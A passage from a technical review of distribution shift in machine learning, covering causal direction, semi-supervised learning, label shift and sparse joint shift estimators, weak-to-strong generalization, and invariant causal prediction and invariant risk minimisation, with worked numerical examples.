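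Unlabelled inputs can still reduce a model's average error in the causal direction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that unlabelled data show which inputs are common, and so where accuracy matters most. This helps when the model is too simple to fit every input well. A modest gain from unlabelled data on a causal task is therefore compatible with the theory.

### Tests of the prediction

Schölkopf and colleagues used results from three earlier studies rather than running new experiments. They sorted the datasets by causal direction and compared semi-supervised methods with ordinary ones. They put a dataset in the anticausal group if at least one input was an effect of the outcome or shared a hidden cause with it.

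| Earlier results | Causal datasets | Anticausal or confounded datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 classification benchmarks, 11 methods | 1, no significant gain | Most improved |
| 26 classification datasets, self-training | 3, no significant gain | Several improved |
| 31 regression datasets, co-regularised least squares | 9, usually little gain (p = 0.65) | 7, all improved (p = 0.016) |

The researchers could not classify the remaining datasets. The regression results are the most convincing, partly because they sorted those datasets before the analysis. The p-value of 0.016 is also the lowest that their two-sided test can give with seven datasets. But the classification studies contain only four causal datasets in total, and the researchers describe their sorting of those studies as subjective. A lack of significant improvement in so few datasets is weak evidence that unlabelled data cannot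 help.

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, made a larger comparison using language tasks. They counted a task as causal if people produced the output from the input, as in summarising an article. Semi-supervised learning improved performance by an average of 0.04 points across 55 published results on causal tasks, compared with 1.70 points across 50 results on anticausal tasks (p = 0.011). These averages fit the prediction well, but the standard deviation for causal tasks was 4.23 points, so unlabelled data often helped or hurt performance noticeably on those tasks. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that selection bias and uneven amounts of research across tasks could have affected the comparison.

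They found the opposite pattern for domain adaptation, in which developers adjust a source model using a few labelled examples from the target. Adaptation improved performance by an average of 5.18 points in 22 causal results and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones. They take this as support for the theory, since a stable mechanism should be easier to transfer. But if p(y|x) were the same in source and target, target labels would do little to improve a good source model, so the larger gain could also be a sign of concept shift.

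One controlled experiment used English sentences and enciphered versions made by shifting each letter 13 places, with noise added to whichever text was chosen as the effect. Semi-supervised learning raised translation scores by 38 points in both anticausal tasks, and by 2 and 4 points in the causal ones. Causal direction may not explain all of this difference, because the semi-supervised method trained the model to remove noise from text, and only the anticausal tasks required turning noisy text into clean text.

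Jin and colleagues also tested the independence assumption more directly. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so they used language and translation models to estimate the compressed size of pairs of original and translated sentences. In five of six datasets, compressing the original first and then the translation given the original took less space than the reverse order. For English originals with Spanish translations, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse. If each order were equally likely to take less space, the original-first order would do so in at least five of six datasets 11% of the time, so this is only mild support for the assumption.

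### Mechanisms can change too

A mechanism that is independent of p(x) can still change, but a change in p(x) is not evidence that it has. If more ticks near the second clinic carry the bacterium, the risk after a bite could rise from 25% to 40% regardless of how many people are bitten. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) lists such changes. In a causal task, "annotation shift" changes p(y|x), for example because annotators follow a different policy. In an anticausal task, "manifestation shift" changes how a disease appears in the body.

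When two places differ in many ways, it seems unwise to assume covariate shift just because the inputs are causes. In the tabular data that Liu and colleagues surveyed, many of the census inputs, such as age and education, plausibly affect income more than income affects them. Yet concept shift explained most of the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico.

The independence assumption can also be false. Doctors in an area with many ticks may be quicker to give preventive antibiotics after a bite, in which case p(x) and p(y|x) change together. Jin and colleagues describe a teacher who adjusts questions to suit particular pupils, so the questions contain information about how the pupils will answer. Independence is more plausible for a physical process than for one in which people respond to the inputs they expect.

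### Which variable is the cause?

Whether a prediction task is causal or anticausal often depends on how people made the labels. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* notes that predicting lung cancer from a chest X-ray is anticausal because the cancer affects the image. But if the label is an outline that an annotator drew while looking at a scan, the image causes the label. *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) concludes that a model trained on such outlines will mainly reproduce the annotation process rather than recover the true anatomy, and that semi-supervised learning should not, in theory, solve a shortage of labels.

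It can be hard to assign a single direction even to a familiar task, because one dataset can contain both. Jin and colleagues classified predicting a review's sentiment as anticausal, since the writer's opinion produces the text. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, suggest that some reviewers instead form an overall opinion by writing out the good and bad points. They assigned a review to this second group if its star rating was closer to the average sentiment of all its sentences than to the average of its most intense sentence and its last one. The group made up 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. They inferred these shares from a psychological rule about how people remember experiences rather than by asking reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

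Data on two variables cannot show which one causes the other without further assumptions. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a general causal model can fit any joint distribution in either direction, because the noise could select a completely different function for each case.

A common restriction is additive noise:

E = φ(C) + N

with N independent of C. Apart from special cases, a joint distribution can have this form in at most one direction. Suppose C and N are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and E = C + N. Whatever the value of C, E varies over a range of width 1. In the other direction, if E is 0.1, C must be between 0 and 0.1, but if E is 1, C can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The size of the error in predicting C therefore depends on E, which an additive model from E to C does not allow.

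When φ is linear and both C and N are Gaussian, additive models fit in both directions, so they can't identify which variable is the cause. *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to show that a joint distribution may not determine the causal direction. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) also notes that the causal and anticausal versions of its linear model can't be distinguished using data from one setting.

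If the analyst already knows that Y causes X, additive noise can also help show what changed in an unlabelled target. Suppose a marker averages 0 in healthy patients and 10 in ill patients, with bell-shaped noise around each average, and 10% of source patients are ill. If the target's two humps are as wide as before but the upper one contains 30% of patients, p(y) has changed. If the upper hump still contains 10% but both humps are wider, p(x|y) has changed. When the humps overlap, Schölkopf and colleagues suggest removing the widest bell curve that leaves a valid distribution, which separates the noise from φ(Y). They call this a rough idea, and it requires φ to stay the same and only one of the two parts to change. (The next section covers more practical ways to estimate a label shift.)

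### When the domain indicator leaves p(y|x) unchanged

A causal graph can include the domain indicator D. An arrow from D to a variable means that the variable's mechanism, or its distribution if it has no recorded causes, differs between source and target. As the first section showed, p(y|x) is the same on the overlap exactly when Y is independent of D given X. The graph shows when to expect this independence.

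Recording a variable blocks any path that passes through it in a chain, such as D → X → Y, or from a common cause, such as D ← X → Y. When X is a common effect, as in D → X ← Y, the path is blocked unless the analyst records X or something that X causes. If the recorded inputs block every path between D and Y, p(y|x) is stable; otherwise it will differ unless it matches by coincidence.

| Graph | What differs between source and target | Stable conditional? |
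|---|---|---|
| D → X → Y | Tick bites are more common | Yes |
| X → Y ← D | More ticks carry the bacterium | No |
| D → Y → X | The disease is more common, and X is a symptom | No |
| D → X ← Y | A diagnostic test gives more false alarms | No |
| D → X ← H → Y, with H unrecorded | A health programme gives out free vitamins | No |

von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, use the common-effect case, D → X ← Y, to argue that covariate shift implicitly treats the inputs as causes. Suppose 20% of patients at each of two hospitals are ill, and a test comes back positive for 90% of them. It also comes back positive for 10% of healthy patients at the first hospital and 30% at the second, which has worse equipment. A positive result then means a 69% risk of illness at the first hospital but only 43% at the second. Illness is equally common at both, so knowing the hospital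 does not help predict it. Once the doctor has a positive result, it does help, because a false alarm is a more likely explanation at the second hospital.

The vitamin example has a similar structure even if taking vitamins, X, also affects health, Y. Suppose income, H, affects both health and whether people take vitamins. In the source, taking vitamins is a sign of a high income. In the target, where vitamins are free, it is a much weaker sign, so the health of people who take them will differ from that in the source. Knowing that the inputs cause the outcome is therefore not enough to justify assuming covariate shift. The analyst must also assume that no unrecorded variable affects both.

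D can also be an effect, if the two settings differ in how people selected cases. Selecting patients by their recorded inputs (X → D) leaves p(y|x) unchanged, but selecting them by outcome (Y → D) generally changes it, as when a study chooses equal numbers of ill and healthy patients.

### Tasks that mix causes and effects

Many models use both causes and effects as inputs. A doctor might use tick bites and joint pain to diagnose Lyme disease, which gives the graph

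D → X_C → Y → X_E

where X_C is the cause and X_E the effect. Joint pain alone is an unstable predictor between the two clinics. If the model also uses tick bites, the recorded cause blocks the path from D, and p(y|x_C, x_E) stays the same. Among bitten patients with joint pain, the risk is 57% at both clinics.

The model in *Semi-Generative Modelling* combines p(y|x_C) and p(x_E|y). It learns both mechanisms from labelled source records, and also adjusts them so that

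p(x_E|x_C) = Σ_y p(y|x_C) p(x_E|y)

fits the unlabelled target records. Unlabelled data can then improve the model even though the distribution of causes has shifted. In the example, 35% of bitten patients should have joint pain at either clinic. This also allows a partial check on the graph. If half of the bitten patients at the second clinic had joint pain, at least one mechanism must have changed, although the records would not show which. A share of 35% would not prove that both mechanisms were the same, since two changes could cancel.

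Von Kügelgen and colleagues also allow X_C to affect X_E directly. They show that, given independent mechanisms, unlabelled data can only provide information about p(y|x_C, x_E) through p(x_E|x_C). They therefore make the conditional cluster assumption, that cases share a label if they have a similar *relation* between cause and effect, even if their raw values are far apart. In one illustration, the two classes follow different lines relating x_E to x_C, each with points at both low and high x_C. Standard clustering separates the low values from the high ones and gets almost half of the labels wrong. Their method fits a line to each class, assigns the unlabelled case closest to either line to that line's class, then refits and repeats.

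In tests on two medical datasets with 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, this method was 65.9% accurate for diabetes, compared with 62.6% for ordinary logistic regression, and 71.9% accurate for heart disease, compared with 52.6%. But a causally structured model that used no unlabelled data reached 66.9% for diabetes, and a standard semi-supervised method reached 74.6% for heart disease. These results suggest that causal structure can be useful, but they do not show that the new assumption is generally better than the usual ones.

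*Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to seven causal graphs. In simulations where every input was a cause, existing semi-supervised methods gained almost nothing from 10,000 unlabelled cases. When the inputs were one group of causes and one group of effects, a method that used the graph improved accuracy by 16.2 points. Training with the missing labels supplied improved it by 22.2 points. On two real datasets, the same graph-based method improved accuracy by only 1.7 and 0.3 points. The large simulated gains may therefore depend on having the right graph and clearly separated classes.

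### What source and target data are worth

Wu and colleagues calculated how much m labelled source records and n unlabelled target records each help. They measured excess risk, which is how much worse the model's predictions are than the best possible ones. The table gives the rate at which excess risk shrinks. In the table, k is the number of unknown quantities in p(y|x) when X causes Y, and k′ is the number in p(x|y) when Y causes X.

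| Direction | What differs in the target | Excess risk shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | The mechanism, whether or not the inputs differ too | Does not reach zero |
| X → Y | Only the inputs, or nothing | k/m |
| Y → X | Label frequencies and the mechanism | (1 + k′)/n |
| Y → X | Only label frequencies | 1/n + k′/(n + m) |
| Y → X | Only the mechanism | k′/n + 1/(n + m) |
| Y → X | Nothing | (1 + k′)/(n + m) |

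When X causes Y, even millions of unlabelled target inputs would not help predict Y from X, and source labels help only if the mechanism that produces Y from X is the same in the source and target. When Y causes X, unlabelled target data always help. If only the label frequencies differ, the source data help in learning the mechanism, and the target data are needed mainly to learn the new frequencies.

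In the third row, the excess risk shrinks to zero even though both p(y) and p(x|y) have changed and the target has no labels. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that target inputs are compatible with any p(y|x), because Wu and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows the mathematical family of p(x|y) and that only one mixture of classes from that family produces p(x). The second assumption can hold for bell curves, but it is generally false for yes-or-no inputs. In the spam example, 65% of target emails contain a link, and countless combinations of spam rate and link rates would produce that figure.

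Even with bell curves, the solution is unique only up to swapping the labels. The analyst can learn from the inputs that there are two groups and how large they are, but not which group is spam. To rule out a swap, the analyst needs a few target labels or an assumption about the classes, such as that spam still has the higher average score.

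## Label shift and sparse shift as assumptions that let the data decide

Label shift, the default assumption when the outcome causes the inputs, has a consequence that an analyst can check without target labels. If p(x|y) is the same in the source and target, then

p_T(x) = Σ_y p_T(y) p_S(x|y)

The target inputs must therefore be a mixture of the source's class distributions, and only the proportions can change. In the spam example, 20% of legitimate emails and 80% of spam contain a link, so finding links in less than 20% or more than 80% of target emails would refute label shift.

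Covariate shift, by contrast, fits any target inputs within the source's range exactly. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, gives this as a reason to doubt that the best-fitting assumption is the most appropriate. A bad fit for label shift is not evidence for covariate shift, which would have fitted well anyway.

### How strict the mixture condition is

The mixture condition is a weak test with a single yes-or-no feature, but a much stricter one with more features. Suppose the word "urgent" appears in 70% of the source's spam and 10% of its legitimate email. If the target's spam rate is π, label shift implies that the share of emails with a link is 0.2 + 0.6π and the share with "urgent" is 0.1 + 0.6π, which is 10 points lower. If 65% of target emails contain a link, then 55% should contain "urgent". If only 40% contain "urgent", the link share implies a spam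 rate of 75% but the "urgent" share implies 50%, so label shift must be false for at least one of the features.

For inputs with many features, Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, reduce each input to a score, such as a classifier's estimated probability of spam. They find the mixture of the source's score distributions for the two classes that is closest to the target's score distribution, and use the remaining distance as the test statistic. To judge whether that distance is too large to be due to chance, they simulate samples of the same sizes in which label shift holds and recalculate the distance for each.

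Data can pass the test even when label shift does not hold. In one of their simulations, source scores average 0 in one class and 2 in the other, and 60% of target cases belong to the second class. If the first class's average also rises to 2 in the target, every target score looks as if it came from the second class. The test cannot detect this change because the target inputs perfectly fit a mixture made up entirely of the second class. An analyst who assumed label shift would estimate that class's share as 100% instead of 60%.

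Weaker versions of the assumption are more likely to be true but harder to refute. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows every class distribution to change by a common factor h(x), which reduces to label shift if h is always 1. The more functions h the analyst allows, the fewer target input distributions the assumption excludes. Factorizable joint shift is weaker still and requires only that p_T(x, y)/p_S(x, y) is a function of x times a function of y. Tasche notes that with two classes, it can fit the target input distribution exactly for any target label frequencies.

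Label shift is most informative when there are many settings. In *Unsupervised Learning under Latent Label Shift*, Roberts, Mani and colleagues show that it can reveal the classes, though not their names, even if no setting has labels. If caterpillars and butterflies are common in the same settings and rare in the same settings, they probably belong to the same class, however different they look. The proof requires at least as many settings as classes, enough variation in class frequencies across settings, and, for each class, some inputs that occur in no other class.

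### The confusion-matrix estimator

If label shift holds, the analyst can also estimate the new label frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, do this using only a classifier's predictions, ŷ. A fixed classifier's prediction depends only on x, so if p(x|y) is unchanged, p(ŷ|y) is too. It follows that

p_T(ŷ) = Σ_y p_S(ŷ, y) w(y), where w(y) = p_T(y)/p_S(y)

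The joint frequencies p_S(ŷ, y) form the classifier's confusion matrix, which the analyst can estimate from labelled source data. Running the classifier on target inputs gives p_T(ŷ), so only the weights w(y) are unknown.

Take the filter that flags every email with a link. In the source, 40% of all emails are spam that it flags, 10% are legitimate emails that it flags, 10% are spam that it misses, and 40% are legitimate emails that it lets through. In the target, it flags 65% of emails and lets 35% through. The equations are

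0.4 w(spam) + 0.1 w(legitimate) = 0.65
0.1 w(spam) + 0.4 w(legitimate) = 0.35

and the solution is w(spam) = 1.5 and w(legitimate) = 0.5. Half of the source's emails were spam, so the target's spam rate is 1.5 × 0.5 = 75%, the same figure as before. To adapt the filter, a developer can retrain it on the source emails, counting each spam email 1.5 times and each legitimate one 0.5 times.

The method requires every class in the target to occur in the source, and the confusion matrix to be invertible. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) states the second requirement as a condition on the inputs: no class's input distribution may be a linear combination of the others. Suppose links appear in 80% of spam, 50% of newsletters and 20% of personal emails. If half of the target's emails contain a link, they could all be newsletters, or they could be half spam and half personal emails.

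The classifier does not have to be accurate, but a better one needs less data. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the weights that is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. The link filter, which is right 80% of the time in each class, has a σ of 0.3. A filter that is right 60% of the time has a σ of 0.1, so it needs about nine times as much data for the same guarantee. Unlabelled target data cannot make up for a shortage of source labels. Vaz and colleagues prove that no method's worst-case squared error can shrink faster than one over the size of the smaller sample.

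Lipton and colleagues tested the estimator on handwritten digits and small photographs. On the digits, its error shrank faster than that of an older kernel method, which they could not run on more than about 8,000 examples. They created each shift by changing how often they sampled each class, so the label shift assumption held by construction. The experiments show that the estimator works when this assumption holds, but not how often it holds in practice.

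### What fails if label shift is false

The estimator relies on the source's error rates, so if p(x|y) changes, the estimate can be wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the spam rate is still 50%, but all senders have begun to use more links, which now appear in 90% of spam and 40% of legitimate emails. The filter again flags 65% of emails, so the estimate is again 75%. If the labels have flipped, as in the earlier table, the estimate is still 75%, but the true rate is 41%.

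With as many predictions as classes, the equations always have a solution if the matrix is invertible, so the only possible sign that label shift fails is an impossible solution. If the filter flagged 90% of target emails, the weights would be 2.33 for spam and −0.33 for legitimate email, implying a spam rate of 117%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero before retraining, since a negative weight would reward the model for errors on that class. Replacing them is sensible when the class is rare and the negative weight is small enough to be sampling noise. But a large negative weight is evidence against label shift, and an analyst should examine it before replacing it.

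As a further check, they suggest reweighting the source inputs by w(y) and testing whether the result matches the target inputs. This uses more information than the predictions alone. They also describe a test of whether the classifier's predictions have the same distribution in source and target, but that test assumes label shift and checks whether the label frequencies have changed.

### Sparse joint shift

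Labels and inputs often change together. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, allow for this as long as only a few features are involved. Let x_I be a set of at most m of the d features, and x_rest the others. The shift is an m-sparse joint shift if

p_S(x_rest | x_I, y) = p_T(x_rest | x_I, y)

The labels and the features in x_I can change together in any way. If m is 0, this is ordinary label shift. If m is 1, it is label shift within each value of one feature.

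For example, suppose half of all emails go to work accounts and half to personal accounts, in both source and target. In the source, the spam rate is 50% for each account type, and links are as common in each class as before. In the target, links have become more common in work accounts and less common in personal ones:

| | Work accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with a link, source | 50% | 50% |
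| Emails with a link, target | 74% | 38% |
| Target spam rate, sparse joint shift | 90% | 30% |
| Target spam rate, covariate shift | 64% | 43% |

Ordinary label shift is impossible here because it would make links equally common in both account types. Under sparse joint shift, we apply the mixture calculation to each type separately and get (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90% and (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 30%. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) focuses on cases like this one, where the label's distribution given certain features changes. In its medical example, symptoms depend on age and disease in the same way in both settings.

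If the analyst knows which features, x_I, changed, the answer is unique as long as the classes' distributions of the other features are linearly independent at each value of x_I. If the analyst doesn't know, another explanation might involve a different set of features, x_J. Chen and colleagues' condition handles this case by fixing the features in both sets. Under either explanation, the remaining features follow the source's class distributions among cases that share those fixed values. If those distributions are linearly independent, only one set of class proportions fits the target inputs, so both explanations give the same joint distribution.

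The shift has to be sparse because if m is half of d or more, the two sets could together include every feature, leaving none to determine the proportions. Tasche points out that the condition also fails if the fixed features contain all the information about the label that the inputs can provide.

Even when sparse joint shift has a unique solution, we cannot tell from the inputs whether it is the right assumption. Tasche proves that when every class is possible at every input, sparse joint shift and covariate shift can both hold only if p(x_rest|x_I) is unchanged. In the email example it has changed, because links are now more common in one account type and less common in the other. So at most one assumption is true, but both fit the records exactly, and they give spam rates of 90% and 64% for work accounts.

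### Estimating a sparse joint shift

Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, looks for weights that make the source inputs resemble the target inputs. It minimises

D(p_T(x), Σ_y w(x, y) p_S(x, y))

where D is a measure of distance between distributions, and w may depend only on the label and at most m features. The average of (w − 1) times the model's loss, taken over the source records, then estimates how much the loss has changed. The features that w depends on serve as an explanation of the shift.

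SEES has two versions. SEES-c handles continuous features and uses a penalty to keep the number of shifted features small. SEES-d handles discrete features and tries every possible set of m shifted features. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, SEES-d finds the right set if the shift is sparse and a linear independence condition holds.

Tasche doubts that the search always works as intended. A set of features that explains a shift still explains it after the analyst adds more features, so a good fit alone cannot identify the right set. SEES-d also scores different sets by their fit to different groups of features, so the scores are hard to compare when no set fits perfectly.

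In a simulated test with COVID-19 records, Chen and colleagues raised the share of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. The model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. SEES-d estimated a change of 16.7 points, the confusion-matrix estimator 26.3, and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, 1.6. As in the label shift experiments, the researchers built the data to satisfy their own assumption.

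Their tests on natural shifts are more informative. They compared states for employment and income, and years for insurance. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Data | SEES-c | SEES-d | Confusion matrix | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

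SEES-c had the smallest error on all three datasets, while SEES-d was slightly worse than the confusion-matrix estimator on insurance. The results suggest that sparse joint shift is often a better approximation than either simpler assumption, at least for estimating accuracy. They do not show that the method found the features that changed, because nobody knows which features changed in these datasets.

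### Weak labels for a stronger model

Sometimes the target has labels, but from an unreliable source. AI developers may face this problem if they have to train models on tasks that people cannot judge well. To study it, researchers train a strong language model on a weaker model's outputs and test whether the strong model outperforms the weaker one. They call this weak-to-strong generalization. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues treat it as a distribution shift in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025).

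Here x is a prompt and y is the strong model's response. The source is the strong model before alignment, and the target is a hypothetical well-aligned version whose responses nobody has. For the target, the developer has only a weak model's responses, y′, to the same kind of prompts. A hidden variable k, the "latent concept", stands for the way a model approaches a response, such as a persona it adopts. Somerstep and colleagues assume that alignment changes how often the strong model uses each concept, but not how it responds once it has adopted one:

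p_T(y|x) = Σ_k p_T(k|x) p_S(y|x, k)

This is a concept shift that would become a covariate shift if someone could record k. As with label shift, the components stay the same and their proportions change. The weak model's responses contain information about the new proportions, but also the model's mistakes.

Somerstep and colleagues find that two common methods do not generally recover p_T(y|x), even with unlimited data. Weak training fits the strong model to a blend of its original outputs and the weak labels. If the right numerical answer to a prompt is 50, the original model gives 60 and the weak model gives 54, every blend is between 54 and 60, so every blend is too high. The two models' errors could cancel if they were in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect this across all prompts.

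Label refinement instead gives the strong model the weak responses as examples or drafts and prompts it to write better ones. In this framework, the strong model infers the concept from the weak responses and then answers accordingly. Suppose the aligned model should always use a polite persona, but the strong model infers that persona only 90% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels come from the wrong persona, and collecting more refined labels does not reduce that share. The error is smaller when the weak model's responses differ clearly between concepts, but it can be large if the weak model makes mistakes that are improbable under the strong model.

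The target conditional is nevertheless identifiable under further conditions:

- The responses under each concept follow a known mathematical family, and different concepts give linearly independent distributions. The analyst can then separate the concepts in each dataset, although not name them.
- The weak model's behaviour under a concept is more similar between source and target than it is to its behaviour under any other concept. This lets the analyst match the concepts across the two datasets.

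The analyst then takes the proportions from the weak target data, because the source has the wrong proportions, and the responses from the strong source model, because the weak data have the wrong responses.

These conditions are easiest to satisfy when the concept's frequency is the same for every prompt. The paper also covers frequencies that vary with the prompt, but its assumptions then conflict. Its proof treats the distribution of prompts as a mixture with one linearly independent component per concept. Since the paper also assumes that prompts have the same distribution in source and target, the concept proportions must be the same in both, which rules out any shift.

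Somerstep and colleagues call their procedure idealised and say that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They used a simple version to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona. They grouped the strong model's responses into clusters, chose the cluster most similar to the weak model's responses, and trained on it. Weak training made the model less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona, while the clustering method preserved accuracy and transferred the persona fully. This fits the theory, but the task also suited the method, because the strong model's own responses already included the desired persona. If the strong model never produced the desired behaviour before alignment, its responses would contain no such cluster.

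## Conditional distributions that stay the same across environments

Label shift and sparse joint shift are assumptions about which conditional distribution stays the same. An analyst with labelled data from several environments can check which ones have stayed the same so far. If p(y|x) matches in two environments, the relation may be stable, or the environments may not differ in anything that would disturb it. The second explanation becomes less likely each time p(y|x) also matches in an environment that differs in some new way. If the outcome's relation to all the inputs together changes, its relation to some subsets of them may still be stable, so the analyst can also test subsets, of which ten recorded inputs have 1,024.

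### One cause and one effect at three clinics

In the earlier Lyme disease example, a tick bite can cause the disease, which can cause joint pain. The second clinic has more bitten patients than the first, but a quarter of bitten patients have the disease at both. Suppose a third clinic has as many bitten patients as the first but treats many people with arthritis, so 50% of its patients without Lyme disease have joint pain, compared with 20% at the other two clinics. The table gives the risk of Lyme disease among patients with the listed signs:

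| Signs | First clinic | Second clinic | Third clinic | Same everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 5% | 15% | 5% | No |
| Tick bite | 25% | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| Joint pain | 17% | 41% | 8% | No |
| Tick bite and joint pain | 57% | 57% | 35% | No |

Only the cause has a stable relation to the disease at all three clinics. An analyst with data from just the first two would find the combination of bite and joint pain equally stable.

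### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, test whether the outcome's distribution given that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that the test rejects.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

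With enough data from all three clinics, only the subset {bite} remains. With data from the first two, {bite} and {bite, joint pain} both remain, but the method still reports only the bite.

Let S* be a set of inputs given which the outcome really does have the same distribution in every environment. If each test has a false-alarm rate of at most α, then

P(every reported input belongs to S*) ≥ 1 − α

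The test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the intersection of the accepted sets is a subset of S*. The analyst can run 1,024 tests without correcting for their number, because only a false rejection of S* can lead to a false report.

To interpret the reported inputs as causes, the analyst has to assume that the outcome's conditional distribution given its direct causes is the same in every environment. This holds if no environment changes how the outcome responds to its direct causes, and if no hidden variable affects both the outcome and those causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) calls the first condition modularity. The causes may change across environments, and the analyst does not need to know what changed in each one. But the analyst must not define the environments by the outcome or its effects, for example by treating patients with and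 without joint pain as two environments.

These tests also require assumptions. The conditional distribution of Y is the same in every environment when Y is independent of the environment given the chosen inputs, so Shah and Peters's theorem applies when those inputs are continuous. Peters and colleagues mostly assume a linear relation with Gaussian noise. One of their tests fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

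The method sometimes returns no inputs, for example because the environments are too similar. The first and third clinics both have a 5% rate of Lyme disease, so an analyst who had only those two would accept the empty subset, which would make the intersection empty. Bitten patients have a higher risk than others at each clinic, but bites are equally common at both, so comparing the two clinics gives no evidence that bites are a cause. The result is also empty if two accepted subsets have no input in common, which can happen when two inputs are near-copies.

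The method also reports nothing if the tests reject every subset, as they might if more ticks carried the bacterium near one of the clinics. Peters and colleagues count this as a safe result because the method has not named a false cause. But for an analyst who wants to know what kind of shift occurred, it is very different from an empty result due to similar environments. If the tests are valid, rejecting every subset means that there is a concept shift whichever of the recorded inputs the analyst uses. It is therefore worth looking at the individual tests as well as their intersection. (Fitting a straight line to a curved relation can also cause every subset to fail.)

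If the mechanism that produces the outcome has changed, a wrong subset of variables might still pass the test. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the method would even then report only direct or indirect causes of the outcome, apart from errors at the usual rate.

The number of environments needed depends on how they differ. For linear Gaussian models, the method can find all the direct causes if each input changes on its own in at least one environment. A single additional environment is enough if the noise in every input changes there at once. In simulations of 100 kinds of linear model, the method kept the rate of false reports at or below the intended 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some of them. This caution made the method less successful at finding the exact set of causes. It was the best at this in 23 of the 100 cases, compared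 with 54 for LiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussian noise.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes sense for inputs like bites and blood markers, but a single pixel of a photograph is not a plausible cause of anything. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, which fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, that difference is a clue that the background is an unreliable feature.

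Their method, IRM, looks for features Φ(x) for which the same classifier w is the best possible in every training environment:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in each environment e

R_e is the average loss in environment e. For common loss functions, the condition means that cases with the same features have the same average outcome in every environment where those features occur. This condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction because it allows the amount of noise to differ between environments.

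Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with one cause and one effect:

X₁ = noise, Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise

The first two noise terms have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the third always has a variance of 1. The best coefficient for X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. With both inputs, the best coefficients for X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the data, therefore produces a model that relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect of Y. If something later set X₂ to a million, the model's predictions would be off by more than 900,000. Invariant causal prediction rejects every subset of the inputs, even the true cause X₁, because the variance of the noise in Y differs between environments, but IRM can accept X₁.

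Solving this problem exactly is difficult because every candidate Φ requires a further optimisation in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, has the network output a prediction directly, multiplies it by a number w fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)²]

If making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero, so the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

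The best-known test uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, but a random 25% of labels are flipped. Each image is then coloured red or green so that the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The relation between the whole image and the label therefore changes across environments, which is a concept shift, but the relation between the digit's shape and the label stays the same.

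| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM performed nearly as well as the model that had no access to colour. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which is impossible when that environment has not occurred yet. With settings chosen at random, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training. When Kamath and colleagues instead chose the settings that best met IRM's training objective, the model did worse in the test environment than one that always gives a neutral prediction.

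### How invariant risk minimisation can fail

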